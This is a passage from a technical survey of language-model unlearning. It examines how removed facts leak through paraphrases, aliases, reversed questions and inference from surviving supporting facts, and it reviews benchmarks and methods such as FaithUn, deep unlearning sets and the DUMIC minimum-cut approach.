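| Paraphrase | "What does Ilse Corran do for a living?" |
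| Alias | "What is Mrs. Orme's office?" |
| Reversed relation | "Who holds the office of mayor of Wexmouth?" |
| Role or office | "What part did the mayor of Wexmouth play in the ferry affair?" |
| Relative | "What does Daniel Orme's wife do?" |
| Identifying description | "What office did the former lighthouse keeper go on to hold?" |
| One-step inference | Orme's wife is the mayor, and Orme's wife is Ilse Corran, so Corran is the mayor |
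| Usual context | "Describe a council meeting in Wexmouth." |

When one of these associations reveals that Corran is mayor, the developer needs to know where the answer came from. The model may have recalled it, because the fact is still in the weights and only the tested wording has stopped producing it. The model or the user may have inferred it from other facts that the model kept. Or the question may have supplied it. If a user asks why Mayor Corran chose a friend's ferry firm, a model that calls her the mayor is only repeating the question.

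More training on the target should help when the model recalls the entity, but when it infers the entity from supporting facts, those facts need to be removed. Changing the weights would not help much when the question supplies the answer.

### Paraphrases, aliases and reversed questions

Paraphrases give the clearest evidence of recall, because rewording a question adds no information and requires no inference. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested more than a dozen unlearning methods on three datasets. In one example, a model no longer gave the answer to the original question but did when they reworded it.

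Some researchers argue that removing a fact should also stop a model from answering three kinds of related question. Subject-replaced questions refer to the same subject in another way, relation-reversed questions give the object and ask for the subject, and one-hop questions need one further fact. Only the one-hop questions involve inference, so if a model still answers the other two kinds, the fact was most likely never removed.

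Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, measured how often this happens. For each example they wanted GPT-2 Medium to forget, they wrote several test questions, including paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank sentences, reversed relations, aliases and questions about related facts. They counted a reply as a leak if its vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with the vector of the removed answer. When they used only the forget set to unlearn whole answers from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, about 93 percent of the questions still produced leaks.

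They then extended the forgetting, with less force, to other training examples. To choose these, they built a graph linking examples that share people, relations or values, have similar meanings, or have similar gradients. Each example gets a score that rises with the number and strength of its links to the forget set and falls with distance from it. Including the highest-scoring neighbors reduced leakage to about 47 percent. Leakage fell by 46 points for whole answers, 42 for authors' complete profiles and 18 for sensitive parts of answers, and it fell in all 21 combinations of deletion type and question type that they compared.

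A narrow forget set therefore seems to leave the entity reachable through most of its associations. But some of the improvement may come from forgetting more, since Ma and colleagues also found that larger forget sets removed more. For sensitive parts of answers, the version without neighbors was a poor baseline because its F1 score on retained answers (word overlap, from 0 to 100) was 3.2, compared with 55.1 when Khan and colleagues included the neighbors. Leakage of 47 percent is also still high, and we can't tell from similarity scores whether those answers came from recall or from inference.

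Yamashita and colleagues saw the same gap between the two directions in Mistral, so the case for reversed relations has support beyond this experiment.

Aliases may be less of a problem, if removals carry over to them as reliably as edits did in Cohen and colleagues' tests. Removals probably carry over less reliably to rare aliases, though. The subjects in those tests had entries in a public database, while only a few local newspapers might have used the name "Mrs. Orme".

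### Roles, relatives and descriptions

A question can also point to Corran without using any name, and several recent evaluations include such questions. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) groups its test questions by route, separating aliases from quiz-style clues that leave out the name. One clue describes a Detroit rapper associated with Slim Shady. Slim Shady is Eminem's alter ego, so a correct answer may show only that the model still links the alias to him, not that it can identify him from a description.

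The test questions in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) have the opposite weakness, because they can be too broad to identify the removed author. The paper used GPT-4o to rewrite each TOFU question in five more general forms, without the author's name, exact dates, locations or family roles, and the results could use descriptors as broad as "Taiwanese authors". A model that replies with the removed author's details has clearly leaked them, but one that doesn't may have forgotten the author or may have answered about a different one. A question about the only mayor who kept a lighthouse is a good test of whether a model has forgotten Corran, but "Which mayors had unusual earlier jobs?" is a poor one.

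Yamashita and colleagues' test of naming a person from a relation and an attribute is still the best evidence that descriptions matter. Wu and colleagues' benchmark of family relations, where the rules of kinship determine which facts follow from others, provides the clearest evidence for relatives.

Roles and relatives can also lead a user to a removed entity without the model recalling the entity's name. For example, a model might have learned from an interview that Orme's wife is the mayor, even though the interview never named her. If a user asks what Orme's wife does, the model can answer correctly without connecting the answer to Ilse Corran, and the user makes that connection. A test that checks the output only for her name would miss this, while a test that checks for her office would count it as leakage even if the developer had removed everything the model had learned under her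 name.

### Facts that only look connected

Suppressing everything near the target can easily remove too much. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether unlearning removes too little or too much. Its benchmark starts from 664 questions about 200 famous people, such as which country Tom Cruise is a citizen of. A model that has unlearned that fact should also fail on three paraphrases of the question and on two-step questions that depend on the fact, such as which continent Cruise's country is in. But it should still correctly answer the citizenship question about Andy Warhol, which has the same answer. The benchmark has 1,992 paraphrases, 1,714 two-step questions and 4,671 same-answer questions.

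Training can make "U.S.A." a less likely answer to any question about citizenship. This shortcut looks like forgetting if researchers ask only about Cruise, but the Warhol question detects it.

Yang and colleagues define the two errors by the triples that a question requires. Let κ_f be the set of triples behind all the questions in the forget set, and κⱼ the set behind some other question j that the model could answer before. The removal fails if

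(κ_f ∩ κⱼ ≠ ∅ and the model still answers j) or (κ_f ∩ κⱼ = ∅ and the model no longer answers j).

They call either failure superficial unlearning. Wu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where people can still infer the target.

The two-step questions mostly test dependent facts. If the model places Cruise's country in North America, it may well have used the fact that he is an American citizen, but it may also have learned the continent separately. The continent alone wouldn't tell a user whether he is American or Canadian. A correct answer is therefore more a sign that the target may have survived than a way for someone to recover it.

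Yang and colleagues unlearn with plain questions but test with multiple-choice ones. The answer options make the test stricter by helping the model retrieve what it still knows, but they also supply the correct answer and allow lucky guesses. The overall score can hide a complete failure to forget, because it averages the error rate on paraphrases of forgotten questions with accuracy on unrelated questions, accuracy on same-answer questions, and a two-step score that weights forgetting and retention equally. A model that still knew everything would score 62.5 out of 100, while one that had lost everything would score 37.5.

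The FaithUn paper concludes that existing methods do not ensure faithful unlearning. Its own method, KLUE, does better by updating only the neurons that contribute most to the target answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, on most of the models tested, knowledge removed with any of five methods was easier to recover through multi-hop questions than single-hop ones.

### What someone can infer from what remains

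FaithUn's definition does not account for supporting facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still has the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Neither fact contains the target triple, so FaithUn's definition requires the model to keep both, even though the target can be inferred from them together.

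Wei and colleagues therefore score the surviving facts as a group. They chose 200 targets for each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, from YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million triples. Each target was a fact to which the model already assigned high confidence.

After unlearning, the researchers start from the target's subject and ask the model about possible triples, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options. They adjust the model's probabilities so that they match its actual accuracy, and then compute the entropy:

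H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each option. H is 0 if the model gives all its probability to one option and 1 if it divides its probability equally between two. The researchers keep a triple if the model chooses "Yes" and H is at most 1. They continue from the object of each kept triple, for up to three steps, to collect chains that might lead to the target.

An outside model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then reads the collected triples and their confidence levels and rates from 0 to 5 how strongly they support the target, based only on this information. The effectiveness score is the average of (rating before − rating after) / rating before, so 1 means the target can no longer be inferred and 0 means no change. For comparison, the researchers calculate the same score from the target triple alone.

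In most settings, effectiveness was at least 20 percent lower when the judge saw the surrounding facts, and in more than half it was over 30 percent lower. Many of the largest percentages come from methods that had hardly removed the target to begin with. Of the 40 combinations of model, method and training format, only 12 scored above 0.5 on the target alone, and their losses ranged from about 2 to 31 percent. Only two of those 12 also left at least 80 percent of the model's answers about nearby, irrelevant facts unchanged. They are the first two rows here:

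| Model and method | Effectiveness, target alone | Effectiveness, with surrounding facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, NPO | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, NegGrad+ | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
| Llama 3, SCRUB | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, SCRUB | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other data. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to move away from the original on the forget set and stay close to it elsewhere. SCRUB scores high on Qwen partly because it damages the model, and losing many of the facts around the target makes inference difficult.

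One surviving chain linked the architects B+H to Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the entropy for the fact that B+H created the complex rose from 0.252 to 1.127, so the model was no longer confident in it. But the model retained the facts that B+H is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. From these, the judge inferred that B+H created Brookfield Place. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a firm can work for a property company without designing every building the company owns.

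Facts that the model holds with low confidence can also help someone infer what was removed. When Wei and colleagues included only triples that the model held with greater confidence, the removals looked more effective, so the less certain facts had been contributing to the inferences. In their example, someone might guess that a person runs a company from reports that the person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. In Wexmouth, a few uncertain reports of Corran opening council meetings could similarly suggest that she is the mayor. Logical deduction alone would miss this route, since none of those reports strictly implies that she holds the office.

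The ratings seem fairly reliable. On 50 targets, they correlated strongly with those of three PhD students, and in a manual check of 50 targets the judge never drew on outside knowledge. The judge sometimes missed a chain that the students had found, and the students sometimes missed chains when a collection had 50 to 100 triples. But the judge makes the inference, not the unlearned model, so the experiment shows what a capable reader could work out from the model's remaining answers. That is the right test if the developer worries about determined users. It doesn't show that the unlearned model would combine the facts itself when a user asks about Corran.

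### Context and forbidden words

An entity's usual context is the least tested route to it. A user who asks for a description of a Wexmouth council meeting hasn't asked about Corran, but the two may have appeared together so often in training that the model mentions her anyway. Similarly, an image model can produce a horse when prompted for a jockey, even after a developer has tried to remove horses. For language models, the closest evidence comes from experiments that tell the model to avoid a concept without changing its weights.

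Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, named their study after a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more. They used 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, and 136 prompts in which the concept might naturally come up. Each prompt appeared in five versions. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on all of them and measured how similar the outputs were in meaning to the concept:

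| Instruction added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Outputs naming the concept | Mean similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include the white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention the white bear | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not allude to a large white arctic mammal | 0% | 0.282 |
| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 |

In matched pairs, text written under the direct ban was closer to the concept by 0.012 than text written with no instruction. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, was 0.23, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The effect was 0.19 for the ban on describing the concept indirectly and about 1.0 for asking for the concept outright.

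The result reverses in the comparison with the unrelated ban, where text written under the ban on white bears was farther from white bears than text written under the ban on flowers (d = −0.26). The experiment therefore doesn't show that banning a concept brings a model's text closer to it than banning something else does. Any ban may change how the model writes, perhaps by making it list more of what belongs in the scene.

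The zeros in the table are also less impressive than they look, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named the forbidden concept from their analyses of the bans. For the direct ban, only 375 of 408 outputs remain. If the other 33 all named the concept, the model broke the ban about 8 percent of the time, hardly less often than it mentioned the concept with no instruction. The exclusion also makes the similarity scores harder to compare, because the outputs for the other prompts still include some that name the concept.

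The evidence from inside the model is stronger. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect each concept. At an early layer, the average probe score was 0.073 when the prompt didn't involve the concept, 0.873 when it asked for the concept and 0.883 when it forbade it. The two high scores are unsurprising, since a model has to process the concept's name, such as "white bear", to follow either instruction. But when the prompt only described the concept, the average score across layers was 0.553, compared with 0.138 without the concept. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B gave similar results. The probes show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it to choose its words.

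Some of the outputs suggest how related topics might reveal a concept that the text doesn't name. When told not to mention self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care, from which a reader could easily guess the missing subject. But the prompt had named that subject, so these outputs are weak evidence about whether the same associations would lead back to a concept that training had removed from the weights.

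Training a model to follow such instructions doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge either. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), researchers trained models to withhold particular facts when a prompt told them to forget. The models still formed the correct answer internally until the last layer, where they switched to a reply that they had forgotten. If Corran's developer relied on an instruction not to mention her, the instruction would put her name into every conversation.

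## Which supporting facts have to be removed along with the target?

To make it impossible to infer that Ilse Corran is the mayor of Wexmouth, a developer has to remove at least one fact from every combination that implies it. There may be dozens of these combinations for a well-documented person, many of them sharing facts, so the developer has to choose among many possible sets of facts to remove.

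### Closing off every deduction

Wu and colleagues gave this choice a precise form. Let K be the set of facts in a model and R a set of rules, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y". The deductive closure, written Ω(K, R), is K together with everything that follows from it when someone applies the rules over and over until they produce nothing new. If an unlearning method removes a set of facts U, it meets their standard of deep unlearning when the target k is outside the closure of the facts that are left:

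k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

A method that wiped the whole model would pass this test, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing all the facts in such a set blocks every derivation of the target, but removing only some of them does not. The same target can have minimal sets of different sizes, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest one possible.

In Wu and colleagues' running example, the target is the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also has two supporting facts, that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. If there are no others, there are two minimal sets of facts to remove, each made up of the target and one of the supporting facts, and neither is logically preferable. The number of options grows quickly as families get larger. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, Wu and colleagues found between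 6 and 17 minimal sets, and deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten facts.

This makes scoring awkward, because an evaluator shouldn't penalize a method for removing one valid set instead of another. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the removed facts U with whichever minimal set U* they cover best:

recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that best-matching set that the model keeps. Both scores are 1 if a method removes exactly one minimal set. Finding the best match is NP-hard in general, so there is no known algorithm that stays fast in every case as the number of facts grows. Wu and colleagues approximate it by generating many minimal sets at random:

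1. Put the target on a removal list.
2. Take a fact from the list and find every combination of facts from which a rule derives it.
3. If none of the facts in a combination is on the list yet, add one of them at random. Repeat the second step for each added fact, because it may follow from others in turn.
4. Once the list blocks every derivation, go through it in random order and put back any fact whose return would not make the target derivable again. Stop when no more facts can go back.

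The third step is needed because facts can be deduced from one another. Removing "Wyatt's father is Xavier" achieves little if the model still has "Xavier's child is Wyatt". The last step prunes the list to a minimal set. Different random choices lead to different sets, and the evaluator uses the best match among them. The search may miss a better match, so the reported recall can be too low but not too high.

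The rules are less certain than the notation suggests. The rule about husbands implies that a man's child from an earlier marriage is also his new wife's child. In a real family, the facts about Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father would make it likely, but not certain, that she is Wyatt's mother.

### The same choice in belief revision

Logicians who study how people should change their beliefs worked on this problem long before anyone wanted to edit a language model. In kernel contraction, which Sven Ove Hansson introduced in 1994, a person who gives up one belief must also give up enough others that the rest no longer imply it. A kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies the unwanted one. An incision function selects at least one member of every kernel, and the person gives up everything it selects.

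For the belief that Camila's child is Wyatt, one kernel contains just that belief, and another contains the facts about whom she married and who Wyatt's father is. A minimal deep unlearning set is the result of an incision that selects nothing unnecessary. Under Hansson's own looser conditions, a person must keep the beliefs that belong to no kernel but may give up any belief that does, even all of them. Removing all the supporting facts is therefore a legitimate kernel contraction, even though it usually removes far more than necessary.

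The theory does not specify which member of each kernel to remove. *An Algorithmic Study of Kernel Contraction in EL*, which uses a simple formal logic, treats minimal change both as a search for a small set that contains at least one member of every kernel and as a graph problem. Recent work on unlearning has taken the graph approach.

In belief revision, someone can read the list of beliefs and delete one without changing the others. A developer has to find a model's facts by questioning it, and every removal disturbs other facts. So even if the developer chooses exactly the right facts to remove, training may not remove exactly those facts.

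### An early test on invented families

To measure deep unlearning, Wu and colleagues needed facts with complete and consistent links. Real databases were too incomplete, since some recorded that one country borders another but not the reverse. They therefore built EDU-RELAT, a dataset that describes 100 fictitious people and contains 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules about families. They trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on it and tried to unlearn each of 55 family facts separately.

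The experiments covered gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that first overtrain a copy of the model on the target. One of these, task vectors, subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The other, Who's Harry Potter, lowers the probability of words that overtraining made more likely.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, with an average recall of 0.75 when accuracy was at least 0.8, and an average accuracy of 0.77 when recall was at least 0.8. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss of accuracy, but raising recall to 0.8 lowered accuracy, mainly on other family facts. On the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for birthplaces, birth years and jobs but was only about 0.6 for family relationships.

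Even a recall of 0.8 falls short of deep unlearning. If a method has removed enough facts to prevent anyone from deriving the target, those facts include a minimal set that is enough on its own, and recall measured against that set is 1. Any lower value means that someone can still derive the target, unless the random search missed that set.

The test was also hard for a reason that had little to do with the methods' precision, because each method trained only on the target and had no information about which supporting facts to remove. It could raise recall only by training longer or more aggressively, which damaged other facts, some of which happened to be supporting facts that needed to be removed. The models are small by 2026 standards, but the experiment suggested an obvious improvement, which is to find the supporting facts first and add some of them to the forget set.

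### Searching for paths and cutting them

In September 2026, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* introduced a method for this called DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts). DUMIC only selects the forget set, so a developer can combine it with existing unlearning methods such as gradient ascent and NPO.

DUMIC first searches for paths from the target's subject to its object. For Camila and Wyatt, it would prompt the model for facts about Camila and collect the people and things named in the answer. The answer may omit relevant names, so DUMIC also uses the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, to find candidates that were active inside the model but missing from its answer. It then prompts the model for Camila's relation to each candidate. If the model gives one, that fact becomes part of a path, and the search continues from the new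 person or thing. At the last permitted step, DUMIC checks only for a direct link to Wyatt and collects no more candidates. The search took an average of 80 seconds per target on Qwen3.5-27B and 158 seconds on Gemma4-31B.

A path from Camila to Wyatt doesn't necessarily show that she is his mother, since they might just have worked for the same bank. In the verification step, another language model judges whether the facts in each path support the target, without using outside knowledge. This step removed nearly half of the 2,632 paths found on Gemma and about a fifth of the 3,343 found on Qwen.

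DUMIC next estimates how confident the original model is in each remaining fact by turning the fact into a multiple-choice question with four possible answers and "Unknown", then taking the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Since models can be overconfident, DUMIC rescales these probabilities using 400 true and false statements for each model. This reduced the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy from 14.4 to 6.2 percentage points on Qwen, but only from 7.7 to 7.5 on Gemma. DUMIC drops facts that the model answers incorrectly or with too little confidence.

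The surviving paths form a graph. DUMIC gives every fact a removal cost equal to its confidence, and looks for the set of facts C with the lowest total cost that breaks every path from subject to object:

C* = argmin Σ u(t), summed over the facts t in C

Here u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t. This is a minimum cut problem, which standard graph algorithms solve quickly. The general problem of choosing among minimal sets is much harder, but DUMIC avoids it by assuming that every way of inferring the target is a path through the graph. DUMIC then adds the facts in the minimum cut to the forget set, along with the target.

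### A cut for Camila and Wyatt

To see how the calculation works, suppose that Wyatt has a sister and that the model has five links with these invented confidences:

| Link | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Camila and Xavier (married) | 0.9 |
| Xavier and Wyatt (father and son) | 0.6 |
| Camila and the sister (mother and daughter) | 0.8 |
| The sister and Wyatt (siblings) | 0.7 |
| Xavier and the sister (father and daughter) | 0.5 |

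Each link covers a fact and its inverse, so "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and "Xavier's child is Wyatt" count as one link, and the developer removes both. Removing only one of them would be risky, since Yamashita and colleagues found that a model can lose a fact in one direction and keep it in the other.

Someone can get from Camila to Wyatt through Xavier, through the sister, or through both of them in either order. There are four ways to break all of these paths without removing a superfluous link:

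| Links removed | Cost |
|---|---|
| Xavier–Wyatt, sister–Wyatt | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |
| Camila–Xavier, Camila–sister | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| Xavier–Wyatt, Camila–sister, Xavier–sister | 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.9 |
| Camila–Xavier, sister–Wyatt, Xavier–sister | 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.1 |

Each row, together with the target, is a minimal set as Wu and colleagues define it, and their definition doesn't rank these sets. DUMIC chooses the first row, which removes the two links to Wyatt at a cost of 1.3, compared with 3.5 for removing all five. The model would still have Camila's marriage and both parents' links to their daughter, but it would no longer link Wyatt to his mother, father or sister.

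The result depends on how well the model has learned about each person. If its confidence in both links to Wyatt were 0.9, removing them would lose a total of 1.8, and the cut that loses the least confidence would instead remove the facts about Camila's husband and daughter. The calculation would be the same whether Camila or Wyatt had asked for the removal.

### Targets, all supporting facts, or a cut

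The researchers tested DUMIC on facts from the Harry Potter novels, which contain many family relationships and were probably in the models' training data. They used two other language models to extract a reference graph of 1,862 entities and 4,122 facts from all seven books. For each model under test, they targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting paths among those the model recognized.

They then compared three forget sets. On Qwen, the targets alone came to 100 examples, the targets plus all the supporting facts DUMIC had found came to 616, and the targets plus the minimum cuts came to 236. On Gemma, the three sets had 100, 639 and 232 examples. In both models, the cuts contained about a quarter of the supporting facts.

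In the table, effectiveness is 1 if unlearning broke every supporting path in the reference graph and 0 if it left them as strong as before. "Nearby answers unchanged" covers facts within three steps of a target that are not used to infer it. Before unlearning, Qwen scored 90.0 percent on the reasoning test and Gemma 81.4 percent.

| Model and method | Facts in the forget set | Effectiveness | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
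|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NPO with a retain set | Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| | All supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| | Minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.799 | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| | All supporting facts | 0.963 | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| | Minimum cut | 0.926 | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma, NPO with a retain set | Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
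| | All supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| | Minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.552 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| | All supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| | Minimum cut | 0.690 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

Minimum cuts were more effective than removing the targets alone with all five unlearning methods on both models. The clearest success on Qwen was NPO with a retain set, which gained 0.328 in effectiveness and changed only about 6 percent more of the nearby answers. But with gradient ascent, the cuts preserved only slightly more nearby knowledge than removing everything did.

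On Gemma, both gradient ascent and plain NPO broke the model when the forget set contained all the supporting facts. None of its nearby answers stayed the same, and it failed every reasoning problem. Yet its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 76.0 to about 73.5 percent, probably because that test only ranks ready-made answers by probability, while the reasoning test requires the model to write out a solution. A developer who checked only the knowledge test could have released a model that was unable to write a usable answer.

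Some training runs evidently went badly for reasons other than the choice of facts. When the researchers used gradient ascent with a retain set on Gemma, effectiveness was 0.208 with all the supporting facts and 0.491 with the cut, even though the larger forget set should have broken at least as many paths. Reasoning was 10.6 percent with the larger set and 59.0 percent with the cut.

A larger forget set also means more training on each pass. To separate this from the choice of facts, the researchers enlarged Qwen's target-only forget set to 236 examples, the same size as the set with the cuts. The cuts still did better with every method, but the gap was smaller:

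| Method on Qwen | 100 target examples | 236 target examples | 236 examples with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.871 | 0.926 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| NPO | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.926 |
| NPO with a retain set | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.883 |
| SimNPO | 0.806 | 0.869 | 0.905 |

(SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model.) Depending on the method, between a third and three quarters of the apparent benefit came from having more examples. The cuts also damaged more nearby knowledge in every case. With plain NPO, they added 0.033 to effectiveness but reduced the share of unchanged nearby answers from 87.0 to 77.7 percent, a tradeoff many developers would probably reject. With NPO and a retain set, they added 0.167 and reduced the share only from 92.4 to 89.1 percent.

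The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Average effectiveness on Qwen was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. SimNPO declined most, from 0.996 to 0.485. The researchers suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the paths for the added targets. They ranked targets by their number of supporting paths, so the larger groups included facts with fewer paths. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having more targets from that of having different ones.

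Results were much weaker with LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Gradient ascent with cuts reached 0.789, but NPO with a retain set scored −0.051. A negative score means that the model's confidence in some supporting paths rose by enough to outweigh the drop in others after unlearning.

### What counts as a broken path

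The effectiveness score depends on the weakest fact in each path. If the model answers "Unknown" or gives a wrong answer for any fact in a path, that path scores 1. Otherwise, its score is

(C_before − C_after) / C_before

where C is the model's lowest confidence in any fact on the path. Take the path through Xavier, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. If unlearning lowers the 0.6 to 0.3, the path scores 0.5. If it lowers the 0.9 to 0.65 instead, the path scores 0, because its weakest fact is still at 0.6.

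This rule gives high scores to a model that no longer works, because it counts wrong answers as broken paths. Gemma scored a perfect 1.000 in the runs where it could no longer answer anything properly. Effectiveness is therefore informative only alongside the measures of what the model kept.

DUMIC's score also doesn't test whether anyone can infer the target. Wei and colleagues, whose team overlaps with DUMIC's, used a judge to test this. Both papers call their measure the Unlearning Effectiveness Score, but the numbers aren't comparable. A judge can combine several weak clues from different paths, while DUMIC's score treats each path separately. DUMIC also excludes low-confidence facts before it calculates a cut, so it doesn't try to remove them, even though they can help a judge infer the target.

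Paths that the search misses also stay open. On Gemma, DUMIC found about half as many valid paths as the researchers found in the reference graph, compared with 82 percent as many on Qwen. This may be one reason the cuts were less effective on Gemma, since the score covers all paths in the reference graph, including those the search missed. DUMIC found no valid path for 7 percent of the targets on Gemma, down from 24 percent without the Jacobian lens. For a real mayor, a developer would have no set of seven novels from which to build a reference graph, and so would have trouble even estimating how many paths remained.

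### Inferences that are not paths

DUMIC works best when each inference is a chain of facts from the subject to the object. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests six forms of inference, and several don't fit this description well. The six are following a chain, applying a general rule to a case, transferring a fact between two names for the same person, finding what satisfies several conditions, eliminating alternatives, and reasoning backward from a false consequence.

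Supporting facts are hard to identify when they imply the target by elimination. Suppose a model has lost the fact that Corran is the mayor but still has the facts that she was one of four candidates in Wexmouth's last election and that the other three lost. Anyone could conclude that Corran won. A path connects Corran to the election and the election to the mayor's office, but a judge who read only those two facts would rightly say that standing for office doesn't show that she won. DUMIC would therefore discard the path, which also leaves out the three losses needed to complete the inference.

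Elimination questions can be harder to block than chain questions. NPO reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 60.6 percent on chain questions but by only 31.4 percent on elimination questions. For Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 65.9 and 15.9 percent. Gradient ascent and task vectors showed the same pattern on all three models in the benchmark. Three other methods gave mixed results, and on Llama all three blocked elimination questions much better than chain questions. A developer who tests only chain questions could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a method blocks elimination questions.

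The kernels used in belief revision can represent reasoning by elimination, because a kernel can be any set of facts, even one that doesn't form a path. A developer who listed kernels instead of paths could handle the election example, but would lose the fast algorithm for finding the minimum cut.

DUMIC can also remove more facts than necessary because it merges the verified paths into one graph and then breaks every route through it. Merging can create new routes that join the start of one path to the end of another but don't support the target, and DUMIC has to break these too.

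### Confidence as a price

DUMIC uses the model's confidence in a fact to measure how much losing it would matter. This tends to protect facts that the model has learned well, and it requires no human judgment. But a model may be more confident of a trivial fact than of an important one. Its training data may include dozens of feature articles that mention Corran's lighthouse and only one interview in which her husband describes their marriage, although Orme's readers would miss the interview more.

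Confidence also doesn't measure how much else depends on a fact. If a model loses the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, it may no longer be able to answer questions about Wyatt's grandparents or cousins. Many more facts can depend on one fact than on another with the same confidence, but the cut treats removing either one as an equal loss.

The same algorithm works with different weights. A developer could give higher weights to facts with many dependents, or to facts that the public has a reason to know. Corran's part in the ferry contract could have such a high weight that the algorithm would keep it whenever removing other facts was enough. Someone would have to set those weights, and choosing what to protect is a separate problem.

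### Keeping the neighbors and removing only the target

The results in *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) seem to make removing supporting facts unnecessary. Its method, NEDS, uses NPO to suppress the target while training the model to preserve ten closely related facts. It was tested on Llama 3 8B with facts from Wikidata. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, NEDS scored 1.000 on direct questions, paraphrases and questions that required two or three steps, while NPO alone scored 0.635, 0.595 and 0.406 respectively. NEDS scored lower on reversed questions, at 0.725. Its score for retained facts was 0.698, close to the 0.728 from before unlearning.

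In the multi-step test, the unlearned model rarely produced the answer itself, but the supporting facts may have remained. NEDS preserves facts that are close to the target in the graph and in meaning, and these could easily include facts from which a user could infer the target after asking about each one separately. Removing the target and protecting its neighbors may be enough for a developer who is worried about ordinary users and single questions, but it falls short of deep unlearning.

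### Removing related knowledge without a graph

DUMIC's difficulties with coverage all come from needing a list of supporting facts. In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove related knowledge without such a list.

They began with an experiment on 12 invented people. Each person had ten private attributes, and for each attribute there was a target fact and a related one. For example, the target might be that John has diabetes and the related fact that he needs regular insulin injections. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B in different ways and then used gradient ascent:

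| Facts learned | Facts unlearned | Result for the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and related facts | Targets | Weakest forgetting |
| Targets only | Targets | Better forgetting |
| Targets and related facts | Targets and related facts | Better forgetting |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model used the related facts to reconstruct the targets. They may be right, but a model that has also learned about John's insulin has had more training on John, and that alone might make his diagnosis harder to erase. The version that unlearned both kinds of fact also had twice as many examples to unlearn. Because the test used direct questions about the targets, its results don't show whether the model inferred the diagnosis or still recalled it.

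A second observation led to the method. When the researchers unlearned only the targets, the related facts faded too, but this effect stopped after about eight rounds of training. They attribute the fading to gradient similarity, which Qin and colleagues had studied in knowledge editing.

UIPE, short for Unlearning Improvement via Parameter Extrapolation, takes the change that unlearning has made and enlarges it. Let θ₀ be the original weights and v the difference between the unlearned weights and θ₀. The new weights are

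θ = θ₀ + (1 + α) · v

where α sets the amount of enlargement. The part of this change that acts on a related fact has a length of (1 + α) · |v| · R, where R is the cosine similarity between the two facts' gradients. Facts with a higher R therefore change more, and the developer never has to identify them.

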